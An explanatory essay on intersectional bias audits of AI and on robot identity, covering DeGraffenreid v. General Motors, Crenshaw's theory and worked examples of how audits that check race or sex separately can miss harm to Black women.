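# Intersectional analysis of AI and robot identity: why single-attribute audits miss combined harms

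## Intersectionality, bias audits and robot identity: the basic ideas

Intersectionality is the view that systems such as racism, sexism and class inequality act together and produce harms that none of them explains alone. The idea comes from Black feminist thought in the United States, and the term comes from a 1989 law article. Researchers have since applied it to artificial intelligence. Some ask whether software that sorts job applicants or matches faces treats groups such as Black women worse than one would expect from separate figures for women and for Black people. Others study the race, gender and class that designers give to robots and voice assistants, or that people read into them. Both usually start from a lawsuit over layoffs at a car factory in St. Louis.

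### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

In 1975 Emma DeGraffenreid and four other Black women sued General Motors (GM) and the United Automobile Workers union after losing their jobs at GM's St. Louis assembly plant. They alleged that the plant's seniority system continued the effects of GM's earlier discrimination against Black women and so violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination.

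In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the Eighth Circuit set out on appeal facts that hardly anyone disputed. Before 1970, GM employed one Black woman at the plant, as a janitor. Missouri law barred women from working shifts longer than nine hours, so until May 1, 1970, GM kept them off the assembly line except in places where it could send them home after nine hours without stopping production. None of the women who worked in the "cushion room", which made seats and upholstery, was Black. Once hiring opened up, GM took on 17 Black women for production work in the first two years, nobody in 1972, and 137 in 1973. By late 1973, the plant had 155 Black women among roughly 8,500 workers, just under 2%.

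GM's agreement with the union required it to lay off the most recently hired workers first. When a recession came in January 1974, GM cut the plant's workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378, laying off workers hired after May 24, 1968. The layoffs included every Black woman in a production job, but not the janitor.

The layoff rule did not mention race or sex, but it selected workers by hire date. GM had hired almost no Black women before 1970, so no Black woman in production could have a hire date early enough to avoid the layoff. GM hired DeGraffenreid, for example, on June 12, 1973 and laid her off seven months later. She said that she would have applied in 1965 if GM had not discriminated, and a 1965 hire date would have been well before the cutoff.

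In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refused to hear the plaintiffs' claim as one on behalf of Black women and instead considered race and sex discrimination separately. The plaintiffs could sue over race discrimination, sex discrimination, or either in the alternative, "but not a combination of both". The court reasoned that combining the two would create a "super-remedy" that the drafters of the law had not intended.

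On sex, he reasoned that the seniority system had no past exclusion of women to perpetuate, because GM had employed women before Title VII took effect. Those women were white. He also held that Missouri's laws on women's work shielded the company.

The judge thought the race claims viable but wanted them joined to *Mosley v. General Motors*, another race discrimination suit against the company. When the *Mosley* judge refused to take them, the first judge dismissed them without ruling on their merits. Accounts of the case often say instead that he found no race discrimination because GM employed Black men. This oversimplifies the ruling but gets its effect about right. GM's employment of white women defeated the sex discrimination claim, and the race claims could go forward only as general claims of race discrimination, with nothing specific to Black women.

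The Eighth Circuit left the matter unsettled on appeal. It declined to adopt all of the lower court's reasoning but upheld the result under Title VII on another ground, the Supreme Court's recent ruling in *Teamsters v. United States* that the Civil Rights Act protects an ordinary seniority system even when it prolongs discrimination from before the Act. The appeals court sent the race claim back for reconsideration.

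The district court's procedure resembled a *single-attribute audit*, a bias test that compares groups defined by one attribute at a time, for example women with men. Both have a category for women and one for Black workers but none for Black women, so neither records the combination that set the plaintiffs apart from their co-workers. The court, however, asked only whether GM had hired any women, not how many. An auditor who compared the numbers of women and men on the assembly line in 1969 would have found a gross disparity.

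### Crenshaw's argument

In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) examined *DeGraffenreid* alongside two other employment cases and named their common problem intersectionality. She was struck by the district court's worry that recognizing Black women as a class would open a "Pandora's box" of protected minorities formed by permutation and combination. She pointed out that white men who sue for reverse discrimination also combine race and sex. They cannot show race discrimination alone, because the employer does not discriminate against white women, or sex discrimination alone, because it does not discriminate against Black men. Yet she found no court that had rejected white men's claims for combining the two.

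In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, a Black woman said that her employer had passed her over for supervisory and upper-level craft jobs. Between 1976 and 1979, white men held 70% to 77% of the first-level supervisory posts at Hughes, and Black women held 0% to 2.2%. The Ninth Circuit would not let Moore represent all the women at the company, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, not simply as a woman. She therefore could not rely on the company-wide figures on women and had to prove her case from figures on qualified Black women alone. That group was so small that two more promotions would have brought it up to its expected share, and the court declined to find discrimination in a shortfall of two. Auditors of AI systems face the same problem of small numbers whenever they divide their data finely.

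In *Payne v. Travenol*, two Black women sued on behalf of all Black employees at a pharmaceutical plant. The court found extensive race discrimination. But it had already narrowed the class to Black women, reasoning that their interests conflicted with those of Black men, and it awarded back pay and seniority only to the women.

Crenshaw saw that her criticisms might look inconsistent, because she faulted the court in *DeGraffenreid* for treating Black women as no different from white women, and the courts in *Moore* and *Payne* for treating them as too different to represent anyone else. She responded by comparing discrimination to traffic at an intersection. A Black woman standing there may be hit by a car from any direction, or by several cars at once. Sometimes the evidence doesn't show which driver hit her, so a legal system that calls an ambulance only after identifying the driver will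 leave her without help.

Crenshaw wrote that Black women sometimes experience discrimination much as white women do and sometimes much as Black men do. Often they experience both kinds together, which she called double discrimination. Sometimes they experience discrimination as Black women, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". An analyst who knows the separate penalties for race and for sex can predict double discrimination by adding them. Discrimination against Black women as such is the remainder that this sum doesn't explain, which statisticians call an *interaction*.

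Crenshaw uses a second image in the article to explain why the law kept missing it. She imagines a basement holding everyone disadvantaged by race, sex, class, age and so on. They stand on one another's shoulders, with those disadvantaged in every way at the bottom and those disadvantaged in only one way at the top. A hatch in the ceiling lets people climb into the room above if they can say that they would already be there "but for" a single obstacle. White women can say this about sex, and Black men can say it about race. A woman lower down usually cannot, because removing one obstacle would still leave her in the basement.

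These three cases show how some judges reasoned, but not how often employers discriminate in this way. Crenshaw wrote that she could not know the circumstances behind the claims. She also noted that not every court followed *DeGraffenreid*, citing *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association*, a 1980 decision holding that Title VII does protect Black women. But she objected that even the more sympathetic courts treated Black women's claims as an unusual variant and white women's claims as the standard form.

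The idea of intersectionality is older than the term. In a 1977 statement, the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists in Boston, argued that racial, sexual, heterosexual and class oppression interlock, and that their members could not fight one and leave the rest for later. In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gave the name *matrix of domination* to the overall way a society organizes these oppressions through its laws, workplaces, stereotypes and everyday dealings. Crenshaw's image of a junction describes an individual's position within the larger system that Collins's matrix describes. Scholars disagree about how much of either idea is preserved when engineers represent intersectionality as extra columns in a spreadsheet.

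### What a bias audit measures

A bias audit tests whether a system's decisions or mistakes affect some groups of people more than others. The auditor first chooses *protected attributes*, which are characteristics, such as race or sex, for which the law or the auditor forbids unjustified differences in treatment or outcome. Title VII names race, color, religion, sex and national origin. It does not name class, which is probably one reason audits rarely examine class even though intersectional theory often discusses it. People who share a combination of attributes, such as Black women over 40, form a *subgroup*. Two sexes and two races make four subgroups, and adding three age bands makes twelve.

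The rest is mostly division. Suppose that a company uses a program to choose which of 800 applicants to interview, with these (invented) results:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.50 |
| All men | 400 | 160 | 40% | 1.00 |
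| All women | 400 | 120 | 30% | 0.75 |

A *selection rate* is the share of a group that the system picks. It picks 40 of 200 Black women, so their selection rate is 20%. A *marginal rate* is the rate for everyone who shares one attribute, averaged over their other attributes, such as the 30% rate for all women. An *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Women's rate is 30% and men's is 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

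The *four-fifths rule* is a US rule of thumb that an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. A ratio below 0.8 does not prove discrimination, since the employer can still try to show that the procedure measures something the job requires. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The National Law Review reported in 2026 that one of those agencies, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, planned to rescind the interpretive portions of the guidelines.

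The auditor can't tell from these figures whether the program chose well. That requires an *error rate*, the share of cases in which the system gets the answer wrong. If 50 of the Black women could have done the job and the program rejected 20 of them, its error rate for qualified Black women is 40%. Which error matters depends on the use. A wrongful rejection harms a job applicant, while a false match harms a person whose face the police compare with a database. Calculating an error rate also requires correct answers to check against. Researchers have these when they test face recognition on photographs of known people, but seldom in hiring, where nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

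The imaginary company's program selected 40% of white men, white women and Black men, but only 20% of Black women, whose impact ratio is therefore 0.5. A single-attribute audit would miss this pattern. It would find an impact ratio of 0.75 for women and the same ratio for Black applicants, since the program selected 120 of 400 Black applicants and 160 of 400 white applicants. The auditor would conclude that the program has one problem with women and another with Black people, and might recommend a remedy for each. But neither being a woman nor being Black lowered the selection rate on its own, so adding the separate effects predicts a 40% rate for Black women. The interaction is the 20-percentage-point difference between that prediction and their actual rate.

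In this example, the single-attribute audit detects a disparity but misleads the auditor about where it lies, and with other numbers the audit detects no disparity.

### What it means for a machine to have an identity

Unlike the applicants discussed so far, a robot or chatbot has no ancestry, sex or upbringing in a rich or poor household. *Robot identity* means the race, gender, class or origin that designers give a robot or assistant, or that people read into it. A puppet has a sex in the same way, because the puppeteer gives it one or the audience sees one.

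People infer the identity of a robot or chatbot from cues. The color of a casing may suggest skin. Listeners hear a voice as male or female from its pitch, and infer region, nationality or level of schooling from its accent. A humanoid body has shoulders, hips and perhaps hair and a face. Names suggest gender, and often ethnicity and generation. The job is also a cue, because people have expectations about who cleans floors, guards buildings or answers the telephone. A text-only chatbot lacks most of these cues, but it still has a name, a writing style and often a picture or an invented biography.

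Designers can change such cues without changing what the machine does. Apple's assistant Siri launched in 2011 with a woman's voice in the United States and a man's in Britain, though it did the same tasks in both countries. Designers may also create a cue without intending to. Researchers have argued about whether people see a white plastic robot as racially White or just as white in color, a question that experiments can test.

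Crenshaw's point also applies to robots, because their cues combine. A cleaning robot with a woman's name and a foreign accent may remind people of an immigrant maid, a figure defined by gender, origin and class together. The name, the accent or the cleaning job alone would not evoke that figure. An experimenter who changes only the pitch of the voice is running a single-attribute test and could miss this combined effect.

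Some harms occur when a system judges people, while others arise from the machine's own identity, such as its name and voice. When a hiring program rejects a qualified Black woman, or a face search wrongly matches her to a suspect, the decision injures a particular person, regardless of the program's name or voice. With enough records, an auditor can count how many others are in her position.

When a company gives an obedient assistant a young woman's voice, it isn't choosing among applicants, so there is no selection rate to calculate. The possible harm is to people rather than to the robot, and it comes afterwards. Users may grow more comfortable giving orders to women, a robot's design may reinforce a stereotype of servants or criminals, and people who never see themselves in the machines presented as clever may conclude that people like them are not clever. The evidence therefore has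 to come from watching how people respond to machines that look and sound different, studying what designers build, and asking the people whom the stereotypes concern.

One product can do both kinds of harm. A voice assistant might misunderstand Black women's speech more often than other people's and also answer everyone in the voice of a polite white secretary. An audit of its transcription errors could detect the misunderstanding, but it would not measure the effect of the voice.

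## The theoretical argument from Black feminist thought

The layoffs at General Motors fell harder on Black women than figures for all women or for all Black workers would have shown. They may also have involved a kind of discrimination that only Black women faced, and they certainly grew out of the company's rules and earlier hiring. Writers on AI often use "intersectionality" to make all three claims at once, but each needs its own evidence, and any one could be true while the others are false.

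### Three claims and their tests

The *statistical claim* is that some subgroups fare worse than marginal rates show. An auditor tests it by looking for an interaction in a system's results. The claim holds for that system if there is a large interaction to Black women's disadvantage and fails if there is none, but neither result carries over to other systems.

The *constitutive claim* is that the harm to Black women differs in kind from the harms to white women and Black men, so that no sum of those two describes it. Comparing rates can't settle this, because the same discrimination can appear to have a combined effect or none, depending on whether we add or multiply the penalties. Suppose a program selects 40% of white men, 20% of white women, 20% of Black men and 10% of Black women (the numbers are invented). If we add the two 20-point penalties, we expect the program to select no Black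 women, so they seem to do better than expected. If we multiply instead, with each attribute halving the rate, we expect 10%, which matches the actual rate.

Evidence for or against the constitutive claim comes from the content of a harm, not from how often it occurs. Schelenz (2025), in *Black feminism and Artificial Intelligence*, points to the stock figures of the "Mammy", a devoted servant, the "Jezebel", a promiscuous woman, and the "Sapphire", an angry one. These are caricatures of Black women in particular, and combining a caricature of women with a caricature of Black people would not produce them. If an employer rejected white women for fear that they would leave to have children, and Black women for seeming angry, at the same rate, a table of selection rates would show no difference between the two groups. The constitutive claim would be weaker if women of every race and Black people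 of both sexes met the same treatment, and Black women just got more of it.

The *structural claim* is that institutions and power cause oppression, not people's attributes. The philosopher Youjin Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that Black women's oppression comes from being Black and being a woman under racism and sexism, not from those identities in themselves. The best evidence for this is a change in outcomes that follows a change in institutions while the people stay the same, as when General Motors began to hire Black women for production in St. Louis in 1970.

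The structural claim would be weakened if engineers permanently eliminated a disparity by correcting a camera's exposure, without any institution having to change. But the claim becomes very hard to refute if its defenders count any cause as structural once they have traced it back far enough. They could then cite even the bad exposure as evidence of whose faces the camera's makers had in mind.

### Noble, Benjamin and Hoffmann on AI

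The best-known application of these ideas to AI is Safiya Noble's work on Google. Noble, a scholar of information systems, searched for "black girls" and got mostly pornographic websites, although she had not typed "porn" or "sex". Her book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) also discusses how searches for "unprofessional hairstyles for work" brought up pictures of Black women, while searches for "professional" ones brought up white women. Kong notes that Google changed the results after they spread on social media.

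This is fairly direct evidence for the constitutive claim, because the harm lies in what the results depict. The natural comparisons are with searches for white girls and for Black boys. If pornography fills the page for girls of every race, Black girls share a sexist harm with other girls. If it does so only for Black girls, or in a form specific to them, the combination of race and gender matters. A few searches can show that the harm happened, but not how often, because results vary with the date and the user.

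Noble (2016), in *A Future for Intersectional Black Feminist Technology Studies*, makes the structural claim on a much larger scale. She argues that degrading images help to justify Black women's exclusion, and she presents these images alongside statistics on Black women's lives in the United States, such as a median wealth of $100 for single Black women and an incarceration rate three times that of white women. She also discusses the people who extract the materials for digital devices and dispose of the waste, many of them in Africa and elsewhere in the Global South. In her view, researchers who study only how the web represents Black Americans miss this labor. The statistics establish hardship but not that search results contributed to it, and for that link Noble relies on the long history of such images.

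The sociologist Ruha Benjamin, in *Race After Technology* (2019), argues that technologies can reproduce racial hierarchy while looking neutral, a pattern she calls the New Jim Code. One of her examples, which Schelenz recounts, is a mid-century advertisement that shows a robot as a servant and promises "Slavery will be back". Readers can recognize the reference to slavery without the robot having a Black face. One advertisement is weak evidence of public attitudes, but it shows that somebody expected the promise to sell. Benjamin also warns that indifference to social reality may do more damage than malice. This matters for audits because a system can be harmful even if nobody behind it is a bigot.

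In *Where fairness fails*, Anna Lauren Hoffmann (2019) argues that people who try to repair such systems have picked up three bad habits from US discrimination law. They look for a culprit, and when they can't find a prejudiced programmer, they blame "bad data" or a "bad algorithm". They consider one attribute at a time and look only at who is disadvantaged, so they don't ask how the system came to suit the people it benefits. And they concentrate on goods that institutions hand out, such as jobs and loans, so they miss insults like the one Noble found.

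Hoffmann's argument about errors is the easiest to apply. Suppose a benefits office wrongly flags rich and poor people for fraud at the same rate. The rich have time and money to contest the decision, and many of the poor do not. An auditor who compares error rates will pass the system even though its mistakes harm the poor far more.

The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed certifying fairness across "exponentially many" subgroups. Hoffmann calls this an improvement that "still falls short" of intersectionality, which in Hoffmann's account means tracing how institutions create categories such as race and rank the people in them, rather than combining variables at random to see which disadvantages turn up. In *Terms of inclusion* (2020), Hoffmann is similarly skeptical that including more people in the data will solve the problem.

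### How fairness researchers use the idea

In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) checked whether Hoffmann's complaint holds across the field. They collected 30 papers on AI fairness and intersectionality and compared each with six themes that Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge treat as central: social justice, inequality, power, social context, complexity, and relationality (how social categories and structures shape one another). They wrote three or four questions for each theme, such as whether a paper mentions power, and gave a paper credit for the theme if it answered any one of them.

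Of the 30 papers, 97% dealt with complexity, though often this meant little more than crossing several attributes. Only 57% dealt with social context and 53% with power. The share dealing with relationality fell from 60% to 7% when the reviewers required answers to three questions instead of one. One team made its intersectional variable, "EthnicMarital", by joining the ethnicity and marital status columns. Another mentioned "interlocking systems of power" in its abstract but didn't discuss power in the rest of the paper.

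The 53% for power probably overstates how much the field engages with it, since a single mention was enough for credit. The sample is also small. Ovalle and colleagues report that 64% of the papers citing intersectional scholarship discussed power (14 of 22), compared with 25% of the rest (2 of 8). Three people annotated 11 of the papers, but the reviewers confirm only one reader for each of the other 19. More importantly, they measured what researchers discuss, and whether a paper discusses power doesn't show whether it documents serious harms, such as those to Black women.

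Ovalle and colleagues don't reject subgroup comparisons, but they also want researchers to ask why a group is missing from the data and who chose the system's objective. They object to describing a system as exercising power by itself, because that excuses the people who made it. Drawing on Benjamin, they also criticize a team for testing its fairness method on predictions of who will reoffend. They see that task as a product of selective policing, so they don't think fairer predictions make it just.

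Turcios, Smith, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines*, tried to turn the theory into something that machine-learning teams can follow. (A pipeline is the whole sequence from collecting data to evaluating the trained model.) Their five guidelines tell a team to:

- treat social identities as shaping one another, and carry this through the handling of the data;
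- account for the inequalities that produced the data, including the scarcity of some groups;
- respect the history and culture the data come from;
- avoid simplifying identities for the convenience of the mathematics;
- be open about methods, ethics and the risk of spreading stereotypes.

Turcios and colleagues reviewed 23 papers and examined three projects in detail: a study of fairness methods on US Census data, a series of design workshops, and an analysis of texts from the nineteenth-century US South. None of the three satisfied the guideline on inequalities in the data, and the census study failed all five guidelines. Its researchers had too few records on Black women, so they tried training a model on white women and Black men and then testing it on Black women. They also moved people from the "Other" racial category into whichever racial group their data most resembled. In the project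 on Southern texts, a researcher used word embeddings, which represent words as points in space based on the words that appear near them, and found that the texts portrayed Black men as having more authority than white women. Turcios and colleagues objected that this did not match the distribution of power at the time, and that many enslaved people could not write.

Turcios and colleagues object in principle to the census study's training method, because if identities shape one another, nobody can learn about Black women from white women and Black men. But that is partly an empirical matter. If a model trained on the other two groups predicts Black women's outcomes well, the claim that identities shape one another adds little for that prediction, whereas poor predictions would give the claim real support. The framework also requires researchers not to fit people rigidly into equations, a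 requirement that perhaps no statistical audit could meet. The workshops did better on the mathematical guideline than the census study, but they used no mathematics, and the reviewers marked most of that guideline's tests as not applicable. The framework's designers call it preliminary, and they have not measured whether teams that follow it build less harmful systems.

Adding subgroups to an audit addresses part of Crenshaw's criticism. She faulted the judge in *DeGraffenreid* for refusing the plaintiffs' request to consider Black women as Black women, and an audit that counts them as a subgroup does consider them that way. Subgroup counts are the only way to test the statistical claim, but they give weak evidence about the constitutive claim and do not identify the institution that produced the numbers. Hoffmann, and Ovalle and colleagues, fairly criticize researchers who treat the count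 as a complete analysis.

### Kong's dilemma

A common definition in computer science holds that an algorithm is intersectionally fair if some statistic, such as the selection rate, is roughly equal across all subgroups that combine the protected attributes. Kong asks which attributes should count as protected. This objection is more fundamental because it questions whether anyone can count the subgroups properly.

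In one hypothetical case, a hiring program learns from 25 years of a company's records. Asian women rarely won promotion there and many left, so the program ranks them low. It also ranks low those Asian men who are US citizens and attended West Coast universities, because few of them happened to do well, while it favors Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees. An auditor will want to protect the Asian women, but must also decide whether to protect the West Coast graduates.

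If the auditor protects them too, it is hard to see where to stop. Thirty attributes with two values each produce 2<sup>30</sup> subgroups, more than a billion, and most would have a couple of members or none. If the auditor keeps adding attributes, every group eventually contains one person. The auditor is then demanding that all individuals have an equal chance of being hired, a standard that gives women of color no particular protection.

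If the auditor stops earlier, the list leaves out some people, who can make the same complaint that Black women made about separate tests for race and sex. Kong describes this as a return of fairness gerrymandering, in which a system passes on the chosen attributes but treats people with some unlisted combination unfairly.

Either way, Kong argues, the auditor may lose sight of oppression. Some face recognition systems make the most mistakes on Black women, and the immediate reason may be that the training data contain few pictures of them. Kong traces this to poorly paid online workers who may have gathered what they took to be typical human faces, and to engineering teams with few Black women and nobody trained in Black or women's studies. Equalizing the error rates would not change these conditions. This explanation is plausible, but it is a reconstruction, and Kong does not measure how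 much each step contributed.

Kong also denies that equal rates are always fair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate program in philosophy. By a 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a US doctorate in the field. Admitting a third of each group means admitting ten white men and one Black woman. Kong thinks the program may need to admit two or all three of the women to counteract the conditions that kept other Black women away. Kong calls using algorithms to make society fairer "strong fairness" and distinguishes it from "weak fairness", which removes bias after the fact. Readers who believe equal rates are fair will disagree, and dividing the data into smaller groups will not resolve that disagreement.

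### Where an auditor could stop

The simplest reply is to audit only the attributes that the law protects, which gives a short list that an employer can't easily dispute. But the list reflects past political victories. Kong observes that protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly new, and an auditor who followed the law a generation ago would have ignored both.

Another reply, which Kong attributes to Kearns and colleagues among others, is to test only groups large enough for reliable statistics. Kong answers that a group may be small in the data because of the oppression at issue. For example, an auditor who examined the General Motors plant in 1969 and dropped every group with too few members would have dropped Black women. The plant employed only one, which was itself strong evidence of discrimination.

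Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, accept that the groups multiply quickly. By their count, six attributes relevant in Europe produce 2,592 subgroups, even without age. They propose that auditors ask whether a system works well enough for every group, for example whether it is right at least 70% of the time, instead of whether it works equally well for all. They also insist on "minimal justice", meaning that no group, however small, should face a lower standard of fairness than others. This is a sensible rule once an auditor has a list of groups, but it doesn't supply the list. A face recognition system could also be accurate enough for every group while the police use it mainly on Black neighborhoods.

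A more promising approach is to choose groups by social history rather than by combinatorics. The auditor starts with people whom institutions in the field have excluded or stereotyped together. In Kong's example, that means Asian women, whom employers have long passed over, rather than West Coast graduates, who have no history of being excluded. Others can dispute the choice, but it isn't arbitrary, because the auditor can give reasons for it and they can respond to those reasons. This approach also fills a gap that Ovalle and colleagues noticed in one paper, whose researchers proposed leaving out "semantically meaningless" subgroups without explaining what makes a subgroup meaningful.

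The weakness of this approach is that history records only the harms people have already recognized. Kong retells the experience of Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary design scholar, at airport security. The body scanner's operator must press a button for male or female, and the machine is likely to flag Costanza-Chock's body as anomalous either way. Auditors cannot compare false alarm rates for nonbinary travelers if the records have no such category. Machine learning can also disadvantage people who have no history of oppression, such as the West Coast graduates in Kong's example, who lose jobs for no good reason.

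Auditors could meet part of this objection by testing the historically chosen groups every time and letting software search the remaining combinations for bad outcomes. People who know the history, including members of the groups concerned, would then judge whether a discovery reflects oppression, an ordinary engineering mistake or chance. Kong would probably reply that somebody must still decide whose history counts, and that this is a political decision. That seems right, but it is also true of Kong's own proposal to study intersecting oppressions instead of intersecting attributes. Schelenz cites a list by the sociologist Helma Lutz of 14 systems that structure social difference, among them religion, wealth, age and nation. Even with two positions in each, they make 16,384 combinations, so theorists also have to leave some out. Such omissions make a theorist's analysis incomplete, but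 in an audit they may also lead to a harmful system being certified.

Some writers would change the purpose of assessing algorithms. Mirsch (2025) keeps the assessment but adds ten requirements meant to make the design and use of algorithms account for structural inequality. Davis and Williams, in *The Injustice of Fairness*, would replace fairness as the goal with "algorithmic reparation", which centers on repair and redress. Reparation would still require a way to identify who should receive it, so the problem of choosing groups would return.

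### Taking the theory to other countries

If auditors choose groups by social history, they can't use the same list everywhere. Himmelreich and colleagues mention Hungarian Roma in the housing market, French people of North African descent in the labor market, and people of African descent in the courts of England and Wales. Even a direct translation of a group's name can mislead. Vethman (2025) notes that the Dutch word *Zwart* has much the same political meaning as "Black", but people of Surinamese descent may also call themselves *Bruin* (brown).

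Schelenz, a researcher at the University of Tübingen, asks how well a theory that Black women developed from their experience in the United States applies elsewhere. Her main case is a phone app for Afghan refugee women in Germany. She tested a prototype with some of them and held a focus group. The women worried about getting lost and missing appointments at the immigration office, as many newcomers would. But Schelenz argues that German racism, which tends to target religion and culture, may also have made them reluctant to ask strangers for directions. Most of them were unfamiliar with English and the Latin alphabet, which much technology uses. Germany offered free language classes to Syrian refugees but not to Afghans. The women wanted live help from volunteers, simple navigation and spoken messages.

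An auditor who compared the app's performance by race and sex would have missed most of this. Schelenz concludes that the theory applies across countries because systems of power in each set a norm and treat the people outside it as "Other". The norm and the people outside it vary by place.

She acknowledges that Black feminist writers in the United States have concentrated on race, gender and class and have paid less attention to language, religion and wealth. In the Afghan case, language was a large part of the problem, and religious expectations may have affected whether women felt able to share names and photographs online. If accounts of experience describe what refugee women go through but not which policies caused it, readers may assume that the difficulty is natural to refugee women. Such accounts can also hide differences within a group, such as those between a Black woman who works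 as a computer scientist and one who has no internet access.

Schelenz's last worry is about the categories themselves. The theorist Jasbir Puar argues that categories such as race and gender are products of colonial thinking, and that feminists who rely on them strengthen what they oppose. Brittney Cooper replies that in the United States, the state protects only people who can present themselves to it as subjects with rights. In practice, auditors must side with Cooper, because they can't calculate a rate for Black women without a category for them. They can still heed Puar's warning that the category has a history. Schelenz recommends small strategic improvements alongside the larger critique.

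One small study by a sympathetic researcher is modest support for a claim about the whole world. Asking who sets the norm and who falls outside it was still useful, but Schelenz had to add language and religion to the American list of race, gender and class before the theory fit the Afghan women. Some African feminists prefer to develop their own theories. *Principles of Afro-feminist AI Data* (Sinha and Zulfa, 2023) follows the Ugandan scholar Sylvia Tamale, whose Afro-feminism sets out to do this.

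### Questions that need data

Crenshaw allowed that the effects of race and sex discrimination sometimes add up and sometimes combine in other ways. She was probably right, but almost any audit result is therefore compatible with the theory. A theorist can't predict whether a particular résumé screener will rank Black women last, or Black men, or neither, so someone has to test it on actual résumés.

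Testing the structural claim also requires data that few auditors collect. An auditor could follow the same software in two companies with different promotion practices, or retrain a face recognition system on balanced photographs and check a few years later whether the gap has returned. To test Noble's argument about degrading images, researchers would need to show some people those search results and others different ones, then ask both groups to make decisions about real or fictional Black women. If the images did not affect those decisions, they would still be insulting, but they would do less to explain the poverty and imprisonment that Noble discusses alongside them.

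## How a system can pass every single-attribute test and fail a combination

Arithmetic alone can show how an auditor of a hiring program could overlook harm to Black women by comparing only men with women and only Black applicants with white applicants.

### Harms that accumulate and harms that interact

Suppose that 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply to each of two companies, and each company uses its own program to choose whom to interview. These are the (invented) results:

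| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | 60% |
| White women | 56% | 53% |
| Black men | 56% | 53% |
| Black women | 42% | 46% |
| All men | 58% | 56.5% |
| All women | 49% | 49.5% |
| Impact ratio, women to men | 0.845 | 0.876 |
| Impact ratio, Black to white applicants | 0.845 | 0.876 |
| Impact ratio, Black women to white men | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Company A's program selects 116 of the 200 men and 98 of the 200 women, so the impact ratio for women is 98/116, or 0.845. The comparison by race gives the same figure because white women and Black men have the same selection rate. Both ratios are above 0.8, so an auditor who applies the four-fifths rule to one attribute at a time will pass the program. But the ratio for Black women against white men is 42/60, or 0.70, which fails.

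Among white applicants, women do 4 points worse than men, and among men, Black applicants do 4 points worse than white ones. Adding the two penalties predicts a rate of 52% for Black women. Their actual rate is 42%, so the interaction is 10 points.

At Company B each penalty is 7 points. Adding them predicts a rate of 46% for Black women, which is their actual rate, so there is no interaction. Black women there bear both the penalty that white women bear and the one that Black men bear. Each penalty is small enough to pass on its own, but together they reduce the ratio of Black women's rate to white men's to 46/60, or 0.77, which also fails.

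Company B shows what Crenshaw calls double discrimination, which computer scientists sometimes leave out. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) summarizes intersectionality as the observation that the harm to Black women is "more than the sum of the parts". An auditor who took this literally and looked only for interactions would clear Company B.

The two patterns also need different remedies. If Company B removes whatever lowers women's rate by 7 points, Black women rise to 53% and their ratio to 0.88. If Company A removes the 4-point penalty a white applicant faces for being a woman, Black women rise only to 46% and still fail, so Company A has to find out what its program does to Black women in particular.

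The accumulated disadvantage grows with the number of attributes. Suppose each attribute multiplies an applicant's chances by 0.9, which passes the four-fifths rule. Someone with two of the attributes has 0.81 times the chances of someone with none, and someone with three has 0.73 times, which fails. To keep the combined ratio at 0.8 or above, an auditor would have to require a ratio of about 0.89 for each attribute if there are two, or 0.96 if there are five.

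The figures for women and for Black applicants give very little information about Black women. Company A's figures by sex and by race would be the same whether its program selected 18% of white men, 98% of white women, 98% of Black men and no Black women, or all white men, 16% of white women, 16% of Black men and 82% of Black women.

These calculations treat the rates as exact. With real applicants, chance can move a rate for 100 people by several points. Ferrara (2026) warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that audits of small intersectional groups often raise false alarms.

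### What exact parity rules out

Companies A and B pass because the four-fifths rule tolerates a gap. A stricter auditor could demand exact parity, meaning the same rate for women as for men and the same rate for Black as for white applicants. Write WM, WW, BM and BW for the selection rates of white men, white women, Black men and Black women. If the four subgroups are equal in size, parity between the sexes requires

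WW + BW = WM + BM

and parity between the races requires

BM + BW = WM + WW.

Adding the two equations and canceling the common terms gives BW = WM. A program that passes must therefore select Black women and white men at the same rate, so it can't harm only Black women. If the rate for Black women is 20 points below the average, the rate for white men is too, and the rates for white women and Black men are both 20 points above it.

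When the subgroups differ in size, the shortfalls match in numbers of people but not in rates. Suppose 450 white men, 450 white women, 50 Black men and 50 Black women apply, and the company interviews exactly half of each sex and half of each race. If it interviews only 15 Black women, ten short of half, it has to interview ten extra white women to keep the sexes level and ten extra Black men to keep the races level, and therefore ten fewer white men.

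The selection rate for Black women is then 30%, against 70% for Black men, 52% for white women and 48% for white men. White men get only slightly fewer interviews than they would at a uniform 50% rate, but Black women get two-fifths fewer. Exact parity on each single attribute therefore protects a small minority much less than the case of equal subgroups suggests.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In their example, a program accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black people and half of the white people, so it passes a test for exact parity on each attribute while rejecting every Black woman. The word "gerrymandering" comes from politics, where a party draws district boundaries to suit itself, but Kearns and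 colleagues point out that a system can end up like this without anyone intending it.

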